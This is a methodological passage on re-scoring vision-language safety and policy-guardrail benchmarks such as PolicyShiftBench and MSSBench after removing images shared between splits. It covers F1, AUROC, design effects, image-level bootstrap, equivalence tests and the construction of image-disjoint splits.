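A model that blocks everything scores an F1 of 66.7 only when blocks and passes are balanced, as they are on the full Shift split. Dropping the 112 records can change this score even though the model behaves the same way. The score on the remaining records would be 72.0 if all the dropped records were passes and 60.8 if they were all blocks.

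PolicyShiftGuard-7B's published accuracy and F1 imply that it correctly blocked about 305 Shift records and correctly passed about 394. Suppose it got 78 of the 112 shared records right. Dropping those 112 would leave its accuracy at 69.9 percent, but its F1 would be 63.0 if they were all labeled block and 69.6 if they were all labeled pass. These cases are extreme because nearly every image in the benchmark has records with both labels, but a smaller imbalance would still affect F1 to a lesser degree. Reporting the number of block and pass labels in each subset, along with the F1 of a model that always blocks, lets readers see this effect.

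### Recomputing the Policy Shift Score

Dropping an image removes all of its groups from the PSS average and doesn't change the other groups' scores. The accuracy formula therefore works for PSS if f is the share of groups removed instead of the share of records. If the shared images account for 11.2 percent of the Shift groups, PolicyShiftGuard-7B's PSS without those images is between 66.7 and 79.3.

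That share is less certain than the share of records. An image can belong to a group in several categories, and some images may not belong to any group that counts. If the shared images were mostly privacy images, removing them might hardly change PSS but change accuracy a lot.

Every record of a shared image must be removed, even if only some seem to be affected. In the earlier example, the wine photograph's group scored 50 percent because the model got one of the two passes wrong. Removing only that pass would leave two pairs, both correct, and raise the group's score to 100 percent, while removing only the other pass would lower it to zero.

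### Recomputing AUROC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate

AUROC compares every unsafe record with every safe one, so computing it requires the model's scores and not just its decisions. Removing the records with shared images removes an even larger share of these comparisons. If 60 percent of the safe records and 60 percent of the unsafe ones have shared images, only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of the comparisons are between two records without shared images. The AUROC on the full test may then be a poor estimate of the AUROC on new images.

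The full and disjoint figures must also use the same measure. Zhang and colleagues withdrew an earlier estimate of how much worse their probes performed on a new benchmark, because they had calculated it by subtracting an AUROC from the share of correctly ordered pairs within each request. Both measures range from 0 to 1, but they compare different sets of records.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate requires a new threshold as well as a smaller test set, because the old threshold may reflect the overlap, as it probably did on MSSBench. The new threshold comes from the safe calibration records whose images appear in neither the training data nor the test set. Recall is then measured at that threshold on the image-disjoint test records.

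A threshold chosen on one set of images can be badly wrong on another. When Zhang and colleagues applied probes fitted to MSSBench to VSCBench with the original thresholds, the false-positive rate was 55 to 80 percent instead of the target 5 percent. Dropping shared images from one benchmark is a much smaller change, but the new results should still include the false-positive rate on the remaining test records alongside the recall.

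The new threshold should be set on clean calibration records, because setting it on the safe test records more or less guarantees the target rate, as in the transfer analysis described earlier. If too few clean calibration records remain, the data need splitting again.

A mistake in this step can also make a result look stable. One version of Zhang and colleagues' code was meant to adjust for the different score ranges of two benchmarks, but it rescaled the scores and the threshold in the same way, so every decision stayed the same and the results matched the unadjusted ones to four decimal places. Exact agreement between an old and a new score is a reason to check that the script changed the threshold and dropped the marked records.

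Systems that combine two monitors need new thresholds for both. On the image-disjoint split of VSCBench, the SmolVLM2 probe alone caught 34.9 percent of unsafe records, and the safety-prompted pass alone caught 10.1 percent. A combination that flagged a record if either monitor flagged it caught 20.6 percent. It could catch less than the probe alone because Zhang and colleagues reset the thresholds so that the combination also met the 5 percent target on the calibration data. The combined recall has to be calculated from the decisions on individual records, because the two separate recalls don't determine it.

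## How to decide whether a result survived

PolicyShiftGuard-7B's scores support several claims. Removing the shared images could overturn one without affecting the others, so each claim needs its own condition for survival. A company may care about the score itself, 69.9 percent on held-out policies. A researcher may care about the drop from familiar to held-out policies, how the model ranks against others, or how much the training method helped.

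| Claim | What to compare | It survives if |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | One model's full and disjoint scores | They differ by less than a stated margin |
| Gap between familiar and held-out policies | One model's disjoint scores on both splits | The gap stays above (or below) a stated size |
| Ranking | Two models on the same disjoint records | The leader still leads |
| Gain from a training method | Versions with and without the method, on the same disjoint records | The gain stays above a stated minimum |

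The absolute score is the easiest result to invalidate. If all the models lose three points, every published score is wrong but the ranking still holds. However, a change too small to matter for one score can reverse the order of two nearly tied models. Models further apart can also swap places when the overlap helps one more than the other, as with the two monitors on MSSBench.

The gap can support opposite claims. Someone who claims that unfamiliar policies are hard for the model has to show that the gap doesn't shrink much when the shared images are removed, and someone who claims that the model copes well with new policies has to show that the gap doesn't widen.

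A claim that a training method helps must also be tied to a specific measure, because it could survive on one measure and fail on another. Song and colleagues found that shuffling the order and labels of the policies during the first training stage raised the 7B model's average F1 by 7.2 points but lowered its PSS on the Shift split by 9.7.

### Setting the margin before the re-score

The margin is the largest change that wouldn't matter to whoever uses the result. If a company's reviewers can handle another 20 mistakes per 1,000 images, its margin for accuracy is 2 percentage points. The company should write this down before anyone runs the re-score, because a person who has already seen a drop of 2.4 points can easily decide that 3 is a sensible margin.

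*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) shows how to use the size of the effect under study to justify a margin. It treats differences under 5 percentage points as negligible among eight models that scored near the top of its scale, because the next group scored 30 to 48 points lower.

The margin also has to be small enough that the result could fail. With an estimated 112 affected records, PolicyShiftGuard-7B's accuracy on the Shift split can't fall by more than 3.8 points, whatever its answers were, so it would pass with a 5-point margin in every case.

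A dated public record is the best proof that researchers set the margin before they saw the results. Zhang and colleagues wrote their decision rules into their analysis scripts, but they acknowledge that they can't prove when they fixed each rule, so they call the rules "recorded criteria".

### Why records of one image are not independent

If a guardrail fails to detect the bottle in the wine photograph, it will probably give the wrong answer under every policy that blocks alcohol. Those errors all come from one mistake, so counting the records as separate tests makes the score look more precise than it is.

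The design effect measures the loss of information. If each image has m records and r is the correlation between the results of two records of the same image, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

The Shift split has 1,000 records over 152 images, so m is about 6.6. With an assumed r of 0.3, the design effect is about 2.67, and the 1,000 records carry as much information as 374 independent ones. The standard error of an accuracy of 69.9 percent rises from 1.45 to 2.37 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval widens from 67.1–72.7 to 65.3–74.5 percent. (Unequal numbers of records per image would widen it further.)

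Nobody has published r for PolicyShiftBench, but text benchmarks suggest its rough size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for groups of related questions. With this allowance, the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Together with the average group size, Miller's figures imply an r of about 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for the multilingual maths test MGSM and 0.1 for the reading test RACE-H. Over that range, the standard error on the Shift split would be about 1.8 to 2.8 points.

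The correlation can also be negative, because PolicyShiftBench deliberately gives most images both labels. A model that passes everything is right on every case labeled pass and wrong on every case labeled block. If every image had equally many of each, this model would score 50 percent on every image, so choosing other images wouldn't change its score. Its r would be −1/(m − 1), which makes the design effect zero. A single assumed r therefore doesn't suit every model in a table.

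With the individual answers, there is no need to assume r. Apart from a negligible correction, Miller's formula is equivalent to

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² ),

where n is the number of records, s_ic is 1 if the model got record i of image c right and 0 otherwise, and s̄ is the overall accuracy. The inner sum adds up an image's deviations from the average before squaring. Mistakes that come together increase the result, while a right and a wrong answer on one image partly cancel.

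The same problem affects Zhang and colleagues' intervals for recall on MSSBench's image-disjoint split. They use Wilson's formula, which treats records as independent. But their ordinary probe has no access to the request, so all records of an image get nearly the same score, and r is close to 1. With about two records per image, the intervals should be roughly 1.4 times as wide. The fall in recall is still far too large to be due to chance.

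### A bootstrap that resamples images

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new test sets from the original one and measuring how much the result varies. Here it has to draw all of an image's records together, because drawing single records would treat them as independent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, has a function that resamples whole groups this way.

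For the Shift split, the steps are:

1. Give every record its image group, a mark if the image is shared, and the saved decision of each model.
2. Draw 17 groups at random from the 17 shared ones and 135 from the 135 others, putting each group back after drawing it, so that some occur several times and others not at all.
3. Include all the records of each drawn group, once for every time it was drawn.
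4. Compute the full score on all these records and the disjoint score on the unmarked ones, then subtract the disjoint score from the full score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 10,000 times and sort the differences. The middle 90 percent of them form a 90 percent confidence interval for the drop.

Computing both scores from the same draw keeps them paired. If a draw contains many difficult unshared images, both scores go down and the difference between them hardly changes.

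To test a ranking or a training gain, the script uses the same draw for both models and subtracts one model's disjoint score from the other's. To test the gap between familiar and held-out policies, it draws from all 265 images in the test set. Each time it draws a shared image, it includes that image's records from both splits.

The bootstrap needs no new formula for F1 and PSS, which aren't simple averages over records. Miller considers it unnecessary for a simple average, since a formula gives the standard error directly. For PSS, if an image is drawn twice, each copy needs its own identifier. Otherwise the script merges the copies into one group and counts it once.

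*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes an alternative, a statistical model that gives each group of questions its own random shift in difficulty. The model uses a single variance for all the shifts, which is only an approximation when questions are more alike in some groups than in others. Random shifts also can't produce a negative correlation within a group, so the model is a poor fit for a guardrail that ignores the policy.

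Neither method makes up for having only 17 shared images. Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow with so few groups, so a result that only just meets its margin should count as doubtful.

### Why overlapping confidence intervals are the wrong test

A common shortcut is to put a confidence interval around each score and conclude that nothing changed if the intervals overlap. Suppose PolicyShiftGuard-7B had got 105 of the 112 shared records right. Its accuracy would fall from 69.9 percent on the full split to 66.9 percent on the disjoint part. With r at 0.3, the 95 percent intervals would be 65.3–74.5 and 61.8–72.0, which overlap heavily.

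Yet the drop of 3.0 points would be about six times its standard error. The two scores have 888 records in common, so most of the luck that affects one affects the other equally. Only the contrast between the shared and the remaining images can move them apart. If f is the share of records that use shared images, the standard error of the drop is approximately

f × √(SE_shared² + SE_disjoint²),

which is 0.5 points here. The individual intervals are wide because they also include uncertainty that cancels in the subtraction.

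The shortcut misleads in rankings too, since both models answered the same records. By Miller's formula, if two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing the answers halves the variance of their difference. (His own worked example gives a reduction of a third, but its figures work out to a half.)

Ranking many models also increases the chance of finding false differences. Song and colleagues' main table has 21 entries, or 210 pairs. If no two models truly differed, testing each pair at the 5 percent level would still produce about ten false differences on average. *evalci* can correct for this with Holm's method, which requires stronger evidence for each difference as the number of comparisons grows. The claim that one named model beats all 20 others needs no correction, because it holds only if all 20 comparisons support it.

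### Why "no significant change" is not enough

In the invented re-score described earlier, the model got 84 of the 112 shared records right, and its accuracy dropped by 0.6 points. With r at 0.3, the standard error of that drop is 0.8. The 95 percent interval, −0.9 to 2.2 points, includes zero, so the drop isn't statistically significant. But a true drop of 2 points would also fit these data.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that a small enough evaluation can't detect any difference, so failing to find one doesn't show that two results are equivalent. In contrast, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that with more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter will look significant.

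Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Its starting assumption is that the true change, Δ, is large enough to matter:

H₀: |Δ| ≥ δ,

where δ is the margin. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests, checks separately whether the data rule out a fall of δ or more and a rise of δ or more. The result counts as unchanged only if they rule out both. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) shows that testing each side at the 5 percent level is the same as asking whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ.

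In this example, the 90 percent interval for the drop is −0.7 to 2.0 points. The absolute score survives with a margin of 3 points, but the test is inconclusive with a margin of 1 point.

Sometimes nobody set a margin in advance, and choosing one after seeing the results would be suspect. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* avoids the choice by reporting the tightest margin its data support. For a re-score, that margin is the absolute size of the change plus 1.645 standard errors, or about 2.0 points in the example. Readers can compare this figure with whatever margin they need.

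With saved answers, the drop on these 152 images is exactly 0.6 points, so there is nothing to test for those images. The interval accounts for the fact that the developers could have collected other images in the same way. Someone correcting only the published number can report the drop without an interval, but a company choosing a guardrail for new uploads needs one.

### Shared images may be easier or harder than the rest

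Even a real drop in score after removing the shared images doesn't prove leakage, because those images could just be easier. On PolicyShiftBench they might instead be harder, since many were probably chosen as boundary cases under both policy families.

Removing the shared records could change a model's score just by changing the mix of categories. PolicyShiftGuard-7B's accuracy on the Shift split ranges from 15.3 percent on privacy to 95.5 percent on nudity. If 40 of the 112 shared records concerned privacy, and the model had its usual accuracy on privacy and on everything else, it would score about 57 percent on the shared records. Removing them would raise its score on the split to about 71.6 percent, even if the overlap had affected none of its answers.

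A script can estimate how much dropping any 17 images would change the score by removing 17 of the 152 at random, recomputing the score, and repeating this several thousand times. The random sets should have about as many records as the set actually removed, since removing 30 records changes a score less than removing 112. If r is 0.3, about 95 percent of these removals would change PolicyShiftGuard-7B's accuracy by less than 1.7 points, so a drop of 3.0 points would be unusual but a drop of 0.6 would not.

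Removing images at random also checks the script, since it should cause no systematic drop. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check by comparing two samples from the same model, where no true difference exists.

But random removal can show only that the shared images are unusual. Matching helps to explain why. The script sorts the records into cells with the same category, policy and correct label, then compares shared and unshared records within each cell:

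matched difference = Σ_k w_k (A_shared,k − A_disjoint,k).

A_shared,k and A_disjoint,k are the accuracies on shared and unshared records in cell k, and w_k is the share of all shared records that fall in that cell. In the privacy example, accuracy on shared and unshared records differs by 15 points overall, but the matched difference is zero.

With 12 held-out policies and two labels, the Shift split has at most 24 cells, so 112 shared records would average fewer than five per cell. Some cells may have shared records but nothing to compare them with, and the report should say how many records were left out for this reason. If many were, matching on category and label alone is a reasonable compromise.

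Matching can't account for everything that makes an image difficult. Two photographs may both contain a wine bottle, but it may be in the middle of one and half hidden behind a vase in the other.

### Comparing with models that never trained on the benchmark

Models that never trained on the benchmark's records give a more direct measure of difficulty. If the shared images are easy to judge, those models should also do better on them. Subtracting their advantage from the trained model's leaves an estimate of what the overlap added:

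(A_shared − A_disjoint) for the trained model − (A_shared − A_disjoint) for the untrained one.

In the example with 84 correct answers, PolicyShiftGuard-7B is 5.7 points more accurate on the shared images than on the rest. If Gemini-3-Flash-Preview had a similar gap, the most likely explanation would be that the shared images are easier. If Gemini had no gap, leakage or some other effect specific to PolicyShiftGuard would be more plausible.

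The comparison model has to be good enough to score higher on easy images than on hard ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the starting point of PolicyShiftGuard-7B, is a poor choice on the Shift split because its PSS of zero suggests that it rarely responds to the policy. Its accuracy on any group of images would mostly reflect the share of their records that are passes. Gemini and GPT-5.4 are more informative, although nobody outside Google and OpenAI can check whether those models were trained on the images.

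Evaluators should also compare results within categories, because models are strong in different ones. A set of shared images with many privacy records would look easy for Gemini and hard for PolicyShiftGuard.

Human answers would avoid the problem of unknown training data. Song and colleagues' audit tool recorded each person's decision and how long it took. If they released those records for individual images, readers could check whether people also found the shared images easier.

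### What the reported spreads measure

The ±0.0 spreads that Song and colleagues report for both PolicyShiftGuard models don't rule out meaningful uncertainty, because they come from testing the same trained model repeatedly on the same records. Song and colleagues explain that the spreads are standard deviations between runs, not confidence intervals, and leave out variation from the choice of split, from training and from annotation.

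Miller's breakdown of the variance of a score shows what is missing. For independent questions with one answer each,

Var(score) = (variance between questions + average variance between repeated answers to one question) / n.

Rerunning a model measures only the second part. For PolicyShiftGuard, this part is close to zero, as the spread of ±0.0 shows, so its saved answers are convenient for re-scoring. Reruns don't shrink the first part. If r is 0.3, the choice of images still gives the 7B model's Shift accuracy a standard error of 2.4 points.

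A claim about a training method is also uncertain because retraining the model from a different random starting point would change its answers. Rerunning the test or resampling its images doesn't measure that variation, so *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* treats each run's score as one observation. Without several training runs, a re-score can show that one trained model kept its advantage over another, but not that the method would reliably produce that advantage.

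### Survived, failed or undecided

A claim survives if the whole 90 percent interval meets the condition set in advance, and fails if none of it does. If only part of the interval meets the condition, the claim is undecided. Zhang and colleagues also allow for undecided claims in their table, where they label some claims "established" or "refuted" and others "not established".

The results below are invented. They are for a guardrail tested on 1,000 records that use 150 images. Thirty of those images, which account for 200 of the records, also appear in the guardrail's training data.

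| Claim and condition | Full split | Image-disjoint part | 90 percent interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training method adds at least 10 points | Gain of 19.0 | Gain of 18.6 | Disjoint gain of 12.5 to 24.7 | Survives |
| Accuracy changes by less than 2 points | 74.0% | 70.1% | Drop of 2.5 to 5.4 | Fails |
| The guardrail is more accurate than its rival | Lead of 2.4 | Lead of 1.0 | Disjoint lead of −3.8 to 5.8 | Undecided |

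The gains in the first row imply that the starting model, which never trained on these images, also dropped by 3.5 points, from 55.0 to 51.5 percent. Most of the guardrail's 3.9-point drop therefore probably comes from the shared images being easier, so the failed claim isn't proof of leakage. Even so, 74.0 percent is too high an estimate for images like the other 120.

The developers would need more images to settle the ranking. Writing more policies for the existing images would help much less. On a split the size of PolicyShiftBench's Shift split, with r at 0.3, doubling the records per image would raise the effective number of records from 374 to only about 430, while doubling the number of images would raise it to 748.

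## How to build splits that share no images, and what they leave open

New images settle a doubtful result only if none of them appears in the training data. Developers of a new benchmark can ensure this by assigning groups of images, rather than individual records, to splits. The groups are the connected components described earlier, but the script links images from the same case as well as images that match. For example, it links the safe and hazardous scenes for one request.

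### Assigning whole groups

This invented benchmark has three cases. Each case has four records, which combine two scenes with two wordings of one request. The number beside each case comes from hashing its name and reducing the result to a value from 0 to 99. Cases numbered 0 to 59 go to training, 60 to 79 to calibration, and 80 to 99 to test.

| Case | Safe scene | Hazardous scene | Number | Split by case |
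|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practise a golf swing | Empty lawn | Crowded living room | 34 | Training |
| Fly a kite | The same lawn | Field under power lines | 85 | Test |
| Light candles | Bare table | Table beside a curtain | 71 | Calibration |

Splitting by case puts the lawn image in both training and test. A probe that has memorised that image as safe classifies two of the kite case's four records correctly without detecting a hazard.

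The golf and kite cases share the lawn image, so they belong in one group of three images and eight records. The script names the group after the smallest SHA-256 digest among its images and hashes that name. If the result is 88, all eight records go to the test split. The candle case forms its own group, and the script computes a separate number for it.

Hashing each image separately would also keep the lawn in one split, but might put the living room in another. That is enough to support a claim about unseen images, and Zhang and colleagues use this key for the public benchmarks. However, it can leave a hazardous scene in the test split without its safe counterpart, which rules out any paired measure.

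MSSBench has reused images of this kind. Its 300 chat cases have 600 image slots but only 578 distinct files, so 22 slots hold repeats. If each repeat merges two groups of cases, 300 − 22 = 278 groups remain. Both Zhang et al. and Barrios and Barrios report 278 groups.

A fixed hash gives the same split on any computer, and nobody can move an awkward image without changing the rule. But a photograph added next year might match one image in the training set and another in the test set, which would join two groups that are already in different splits. Developers should therefore publish the assignments as a file and leave out any new image that connects two splits.

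### Balancing policies, categories and labels

Hashing assigns groups without regard to what the images show, so the splits can differ by chance. If 278 groups each have a 20 percent chance of going to the test split, it would get between about 42 and 69 groups 95 percent of the time. A category with only ten groups would be missing from the test split about one time in nine.

The developers can prevent this by splitting each category separately. For each one, they order its groups by hash value, assign the first 60 percent to training, and divide the rest between calibration and test. A group that covers several categories can count towards the rarest one.

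After assigning every image to a split, the developers can pair the test images with familiar or held-out policies and drop surplus records until "block" and "pass" are roughly balanced under each policy. Moving a single record to another split, unlike dropping one, can create an overlap, so the developers have to move its whole group together.

If the splits are still uneven, the benchmark's builders can add a different fixed word to the group names before hashing and try again. They should set a stopping rule before they start, for example "accept the first word that keeps each policy's share of blocks within 10 points across the splits". Trying several words after seeing model scores would mean choosing the test by its result.

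Some policies can't be balanced between blocks and passes. The most permissive policy that Piao and colleagues use in SafeEditBench blocks nothing, so its recall is undefined. In such cases, separate scores for each policy, with the number of blocks and passes, are more useful than one balanced total.

### The case for sharing images on purpose

Using the same images under different policies, as Song and colleagues do in their boundary cases, has the advantage that only the policy can explain a change in the correct answer.

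The same reasoning applies to whole test splits. If the Adaptive and Shift splits used identical images, harder photographs couldn't explain a lower Shift score. The comparison would also be more precise. Suppose each score has a standard error of 2.4 points. With separate images, the gap between the scores has a standard error of 3.4 points. With the same images and a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, it falls to 2.4 points. Matching that precision with separate images would take twice as many images.

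Using the same image under both labels also removes cues to the label in the image file. Barrios and Barrios show this on HoliSafe, where an image and a request that are each harmless alone can be unsafe together. A classifier that used only file properties, such as dimensions and compression quality, had an AUROC of 0.866 on the 263 records whose image has one label and 0.503 on the 564 images with both, though the design nearly guarantees the second result.

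The weakness is that the label now has to follow from the text, and the text alone may be enough to predict it. On HoliSafe, the best model reached an AUROC of 0.914 from the request alone, and seven of the 14 models ranked the records better without the image than with it. Zhang and colleagues replaced every photograph in the MOSSBench pairs with a plain grey canvas. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on that input had an AUROC of 0.9645, against 0.9390 for the matching probe with the real photograph. The grey-canvas probes still scored 0.9760 and 0.9731 on the two models when tested on the 133 pairs with no term from an 80-word list of hazards, so obvious danger words don't explain the result.

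A policy benchmark has the same problem. PSS gives zero to any rule that uses only the image, but a rule that uses only the policy can still score above zero. For example, a guardrail that always blocks under "Halal/Kosher Compliance" and always passes under the policy for Hindu communities would get the wine photograph's pair right without using the image. Any benchmark that shares images on purpose needs a baseline that uses only the policy.

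### A crossed design

Sharing images between two test splits doesn't conflict with testing on unseen images. The images can be absent from training and still appear under both policy families in the test. A full crossed design adds images from training as well and covers all four test conditions. It divides the images into training and new ones and the policies into familiar and held-out ones, then tests every combination. These accuracies are invented:

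| | Familiar policies | Held-out policies |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 92% | 84% |
| New images | 86% | 71% |

Each row shows the effect of changing the policy while the images stay the same, a drop of 8 points on training images and 15 on new ones. Each column shows the effect of changing the images while the policies stay the same, a drop of 6 points for familiar policies and 13 for held-out ones. For a company that will apply a new policy to new uploads, the relevant figure is 71 percent. A researcher who tested held-out policies only on training images would report a drop of 8 points and miss that it nearly doubles on new images.

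For the top left cell, developers have to keep some pairings of known images and known policies out of training. The top right cell needs a lookup baseline, because an image's training label can determine its label under a linked policy. The bottom row needs neither step, provided developers don't tune the model on one of its cells before reporting results on the other. Tuning should use a third set of images.

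Labelling need not require much new annotation. Song and colleagues could use their stored answers to label all 265 test images under all 28 policies without asking annotators anything new. Piao and colleagues used human annotators to label SafeEditBench, where adding one policy across 62 pairs would take 124 new judgements.

Images near a policy boundary are scarce. Suppose 10 percent of candidate photographs flip under the familiar policies and 10 percent under the held-out ones. Screening 2,000 candidates would give about 200 images for each of two separate test splits. A crossed test needs images that flip under both families. If the two properties were independent, only 1 percent would qualify, and finding 200 would take 20,000 candidates. In practice the properties overlap, because an object such as a wine bottle matters to many policies, so fewer candidates should be needed.

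PolicyShiftBench's nudity, privacy and text categories have only one held-out policy each, so the developers would first have to write at least one more per category.

Developers can't train on the boundary images in the test set, and the second stage of PolicyShiftGuard's training depends on such images. Editing photographs can produce more, but an edited copy belongs in the same group as its original, so the 62 pairs in SafeEditBench count as 62 groups, not 124 independent images.

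A small crossed core inside a larger image-disjoint test is a reasonable compromise. The core measures the effect of the policy, and the full set measures accuracy on new images. With 50 images, 6.6 records per image in each policy family and a correlation of 0.3 between records that share an image, an accuracy near 70 percent in the core would have a standard error of about 4 points. That is precise enough to detect a large drop in accuracy under new policies, but not a drop of 3 points.

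### Shortcuts that work on new images

When splits share no images, a model can't use images memorized from one split to answer items in another. It can still use a cue found throughout the collection, because each split will contain it.

Zhang and colleagues fitted probes to image tokens, so the probes had no access to the request. These probes still ranked unseen images with AUROCs of 0.8756 to 0.8990 on VSCBench and MSSBench. Zhang and colleagues also fitted probes at the end of the prompt, once with the real request and once with a neutral placeholder. On the image-disjoint splits, using the real request gave no improvement in 12 of 16 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.0167.

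The probes may have scored well legitimately, by learning to recognise dangerous scenes, because the label in both benchmarks depends on the scene. The result shows only that a high score on these benchmarks is not evidence that a monitor combines the scene with what the user wants.

Elsewhere the cue is much cruder. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to simple colour statistics of each image, without any vision-language model:

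| Benchmark | AUROC from pixel statistics |
|---|---|
| MSSBench | 0.5861 |
| VSCBench | 0.5929 |
| MOSSBench, 76 records | 0.8947 |
| VLGuard | 0.9890 |
| MMSafeAware | 1.0000 |

The VLGuard figure of 0.9890 needs caution because pixel statistics can't reach it on the same records. No classifier that uses only the image can beat the lookup table of average labels described earlier, which had an AUROC of 0.721 on VLGuard. The supplement says the pixel test was made within requests, so it may have used a different selection, but Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The MMSafeAware figure of 1.0000 also exceeds its limit, which is 0.999.

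Another benchmark is a harder test for a probe than a new split, because its images come from a different collection. Probes fitted to MSSBench and tested on VSCBench, or the reverse, had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.67 on Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.48 to 0.56 on SmolVLM2. Resetting the threshold can't fix this. Even with the best threshold for the test labels, recall at a 5 percent false-positive rate averaged only 7 to 15 percent.

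Zhang and colleagues compare this with 34.4 to 88.9 percent for probes trained on the target benchmark. Those figures come from request-grouped splits, so shared images inflate the upper end. On image-disjoint splits, the probes caught 29.9 to 41.3 percent. The loss from moving a probe to another benchmark is still large, but far less than 80 points. Its cause is unknown, and Zhang and colleagues withdrew their attempt to attribute it to pixel cues.

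### The four-way control

To find out whether a model's internal states carry both the scene and the user's intention, Zhang and colleagues built a test that neither can solve alone. They took the 300 MSSBench chat cases and added harmless requests to describe the picture. Each group has four records:

| | Observation request | Action request |
|---|---|---|
| Safe scene | Safe | Safe |
| Hazardous scene | Safe | Unsafe |

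Asking how to serve spoiled food is unsafe, but asking for a description of the food is not. Each case produces two groups, for a total of 600 groups and 2,400 records. Cases that share an image stay together, which gives the same 278 components as before.

A probe succeeds on a group if it scores the unsafe record above the other three. A rule that uses only the image gives both records in the bottom row the same score, so the unsafe one can at best tie for first. A rule that uses only the text produces the same tie in the right-hand column. With ties broken at random, neither rule can exceed 50 percent.

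The limit for AUROC over all the records is higher. The best image rule scores hazardous scenes above safe ones. An unsafe record then beats two thirds of the safe records and ties with the remaining third, which gives

2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/6, or about 0.833.

Using a state from an early-to-middle layer, probes that received both the image and the request ranked the unsafe record first in 95.8 percent of groups on Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0 percent on SmolVLM2. No rule that used only the image or only the request could have done this. At the last layer measured, the figures fell to 83.1 and 55.6 percent.

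But the control doesn't require the model to combine the two inputs in a complex way. A rule that adds one point for a hazardous scene and one for an action request identifies the unsafe record in every group, because only that record gets two points. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the image and the text through the model separately and fitting a probe to the two concatenated states. The probe scored 93.0 percent on Qwen3-VL-8B and 85.9 percent on SmolVLM2.

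The joint state was better by 2.8 and 7.1 points. The published fractions fit a test set of 142 groups. If that is the size, the advantage on Qwen3-VL-8B is four groups, which is too few to show much about how the model combines images and text.

Zhang and colleagues state several other limits. All the observation requests come from eight templates, and they didn't test the probes on templates left out of training, so a probe may have learned to recognize the wording of those eight. The control covers only two models and only linear probes, and it doesn't show that a model located the hazardous object, reasoned about it, or would answer the request safely.

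The same pattern would work for policies. Pairing the wine photograph and an edited copy with a jug of water with each of two policies, one against alcohol and one against beef, gives four records, only one of which should be blocked. A guardrail that uses only the picture or only the policy can't rank that record first in more than half of such groups. This closes the gap that PSS leaves for policy-only rules.

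### The audit by Barrios and Barrios

Zhang and colleagues mostly fit probes to benchmarks. Barrios and Barrios examine the benchmarks themselves and 14 open models, which they didn't train on the benchmarks. They fill in a "Benchmark Card" with seven measurements, including how well the file alone and the request alone predict the label, whether models rank scenes better than they label them, and whether a subset without the known cues exists.

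| Benchmark | File properties, AUROC | Request alone, best AUROC | Released subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSSBench chat | 0.879 | 0.500 | 88 pairs |
| MSSBench simulated scenes | 0.484 | 0.718 | 150 pairs |
| VSCBench | not measured (53.2% accuracy) | 0.500 | none |
| ASIMOV | 0.477 | 0.758 | none |
| MOSSBench with SIUO | 0.601 | 0.760 | 544 records |
| HoliSafe | 0.578 | 0.914 | 573 pairs |

(The request scores 0.500 where both scenes in a pair come with the same request.)

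Only MSSBench chat reveals its labels through file properties to a serious degree. The 640-pixel rule described earlier matched or beat six of seven commercial models there. Only Claude Opus 5.5 beat it, scoring 88.4 percent to the rule's 82.3. This doesn't mean that the models rely on image dimensions, since none of the five that Barrios and Barrios could check was clearly less accurate on the 212 records where the rule fails. But because a rule that uses only image dimensions does as well as the other six models, their scores on this benchmark can't show that they understand the scenes.

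The two audits reached different results on MSSBench because their classifiers received different inputs. Zhang and colleagues used pixel statistics and found accuracy close to chance. Barrios and Barrios got a similar result, 54.0 percent, with small colour thumbnails, which do not record the size of the original picture. With image dimensions, their accuracy was 79.7 percent. A clean result from one simple classifier therefore rules out only the cues that the classifier can use.

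This matters for the four-way control, which inherits MSSBench's mix of COCO photographs for safe scenes and web images for hazardous ones. A probe could pass by detecting that an image looks like it came from the web and that the text asks for an action, without recognising a hazard. Passing the control therefore shows that the probe uses both the image and the text, but not that it uses the hazard in the image. A better test would run the control on safe and hazardous scenes matched for image size and source.

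Barrios and Barrios began building such a set. From 600 pairs of scenes, they kept those in which the two images' longest sides differ by at most 20 percent and the file properties give little indication of which one is unsafe. This left 88 pairs, or 15 percent. The size rule scores 50.0 percent on them, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 92.0. A classifier refitted to the file properties of these 88 pairs still had an AUROC of 0.597, so a weak cue may remain. The set is also too small to distinguish models whose scores differ by 4.5 points or less.

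The labels in MSSBench have been checked very little. One annotator, who didn't know the labels, reviewed 20 situations labeled unsafe in the "offensive" category and saw danger in four. Barrios and Barrios consider this sample too small to estimate the error rate. Splitting the images differently would not correct any wrong labels.

### What a benchmark paper should disclose

The first thing to report is the split key, in enough detail to reproduce the splits. "Grouped by request" isn't enough, because the splits also depend on how the request text is processed before hashing. Zhang and colleagues got splits of 724, 242 and 234 records when they hashed normalized text, and 708, 254 and 238 when they hashed the raw text. Each score also needs to be reported with the key used for its split. In the reproducibility notes in their supplement, Zhang and colleagues describe every split as a hash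 of the request text, but their main results use splits by image or by case.

The description of the matching method should include the kind of hash or embedding, the cutoff, how many pairs a person inspected, and how the method handles edited copies. Without these details, "no shared images" could mean either no identical files or no near-copies.

Counts of shared images should cover every pair of splits, including pairs of test splits, and should also give the number of records that use those images. Song and colleagues report the 17 shared images in PolicyShiftBench but not how many records use them. If the developers reused the images across splits on purpose, they should say so and name the comparison that requires it.

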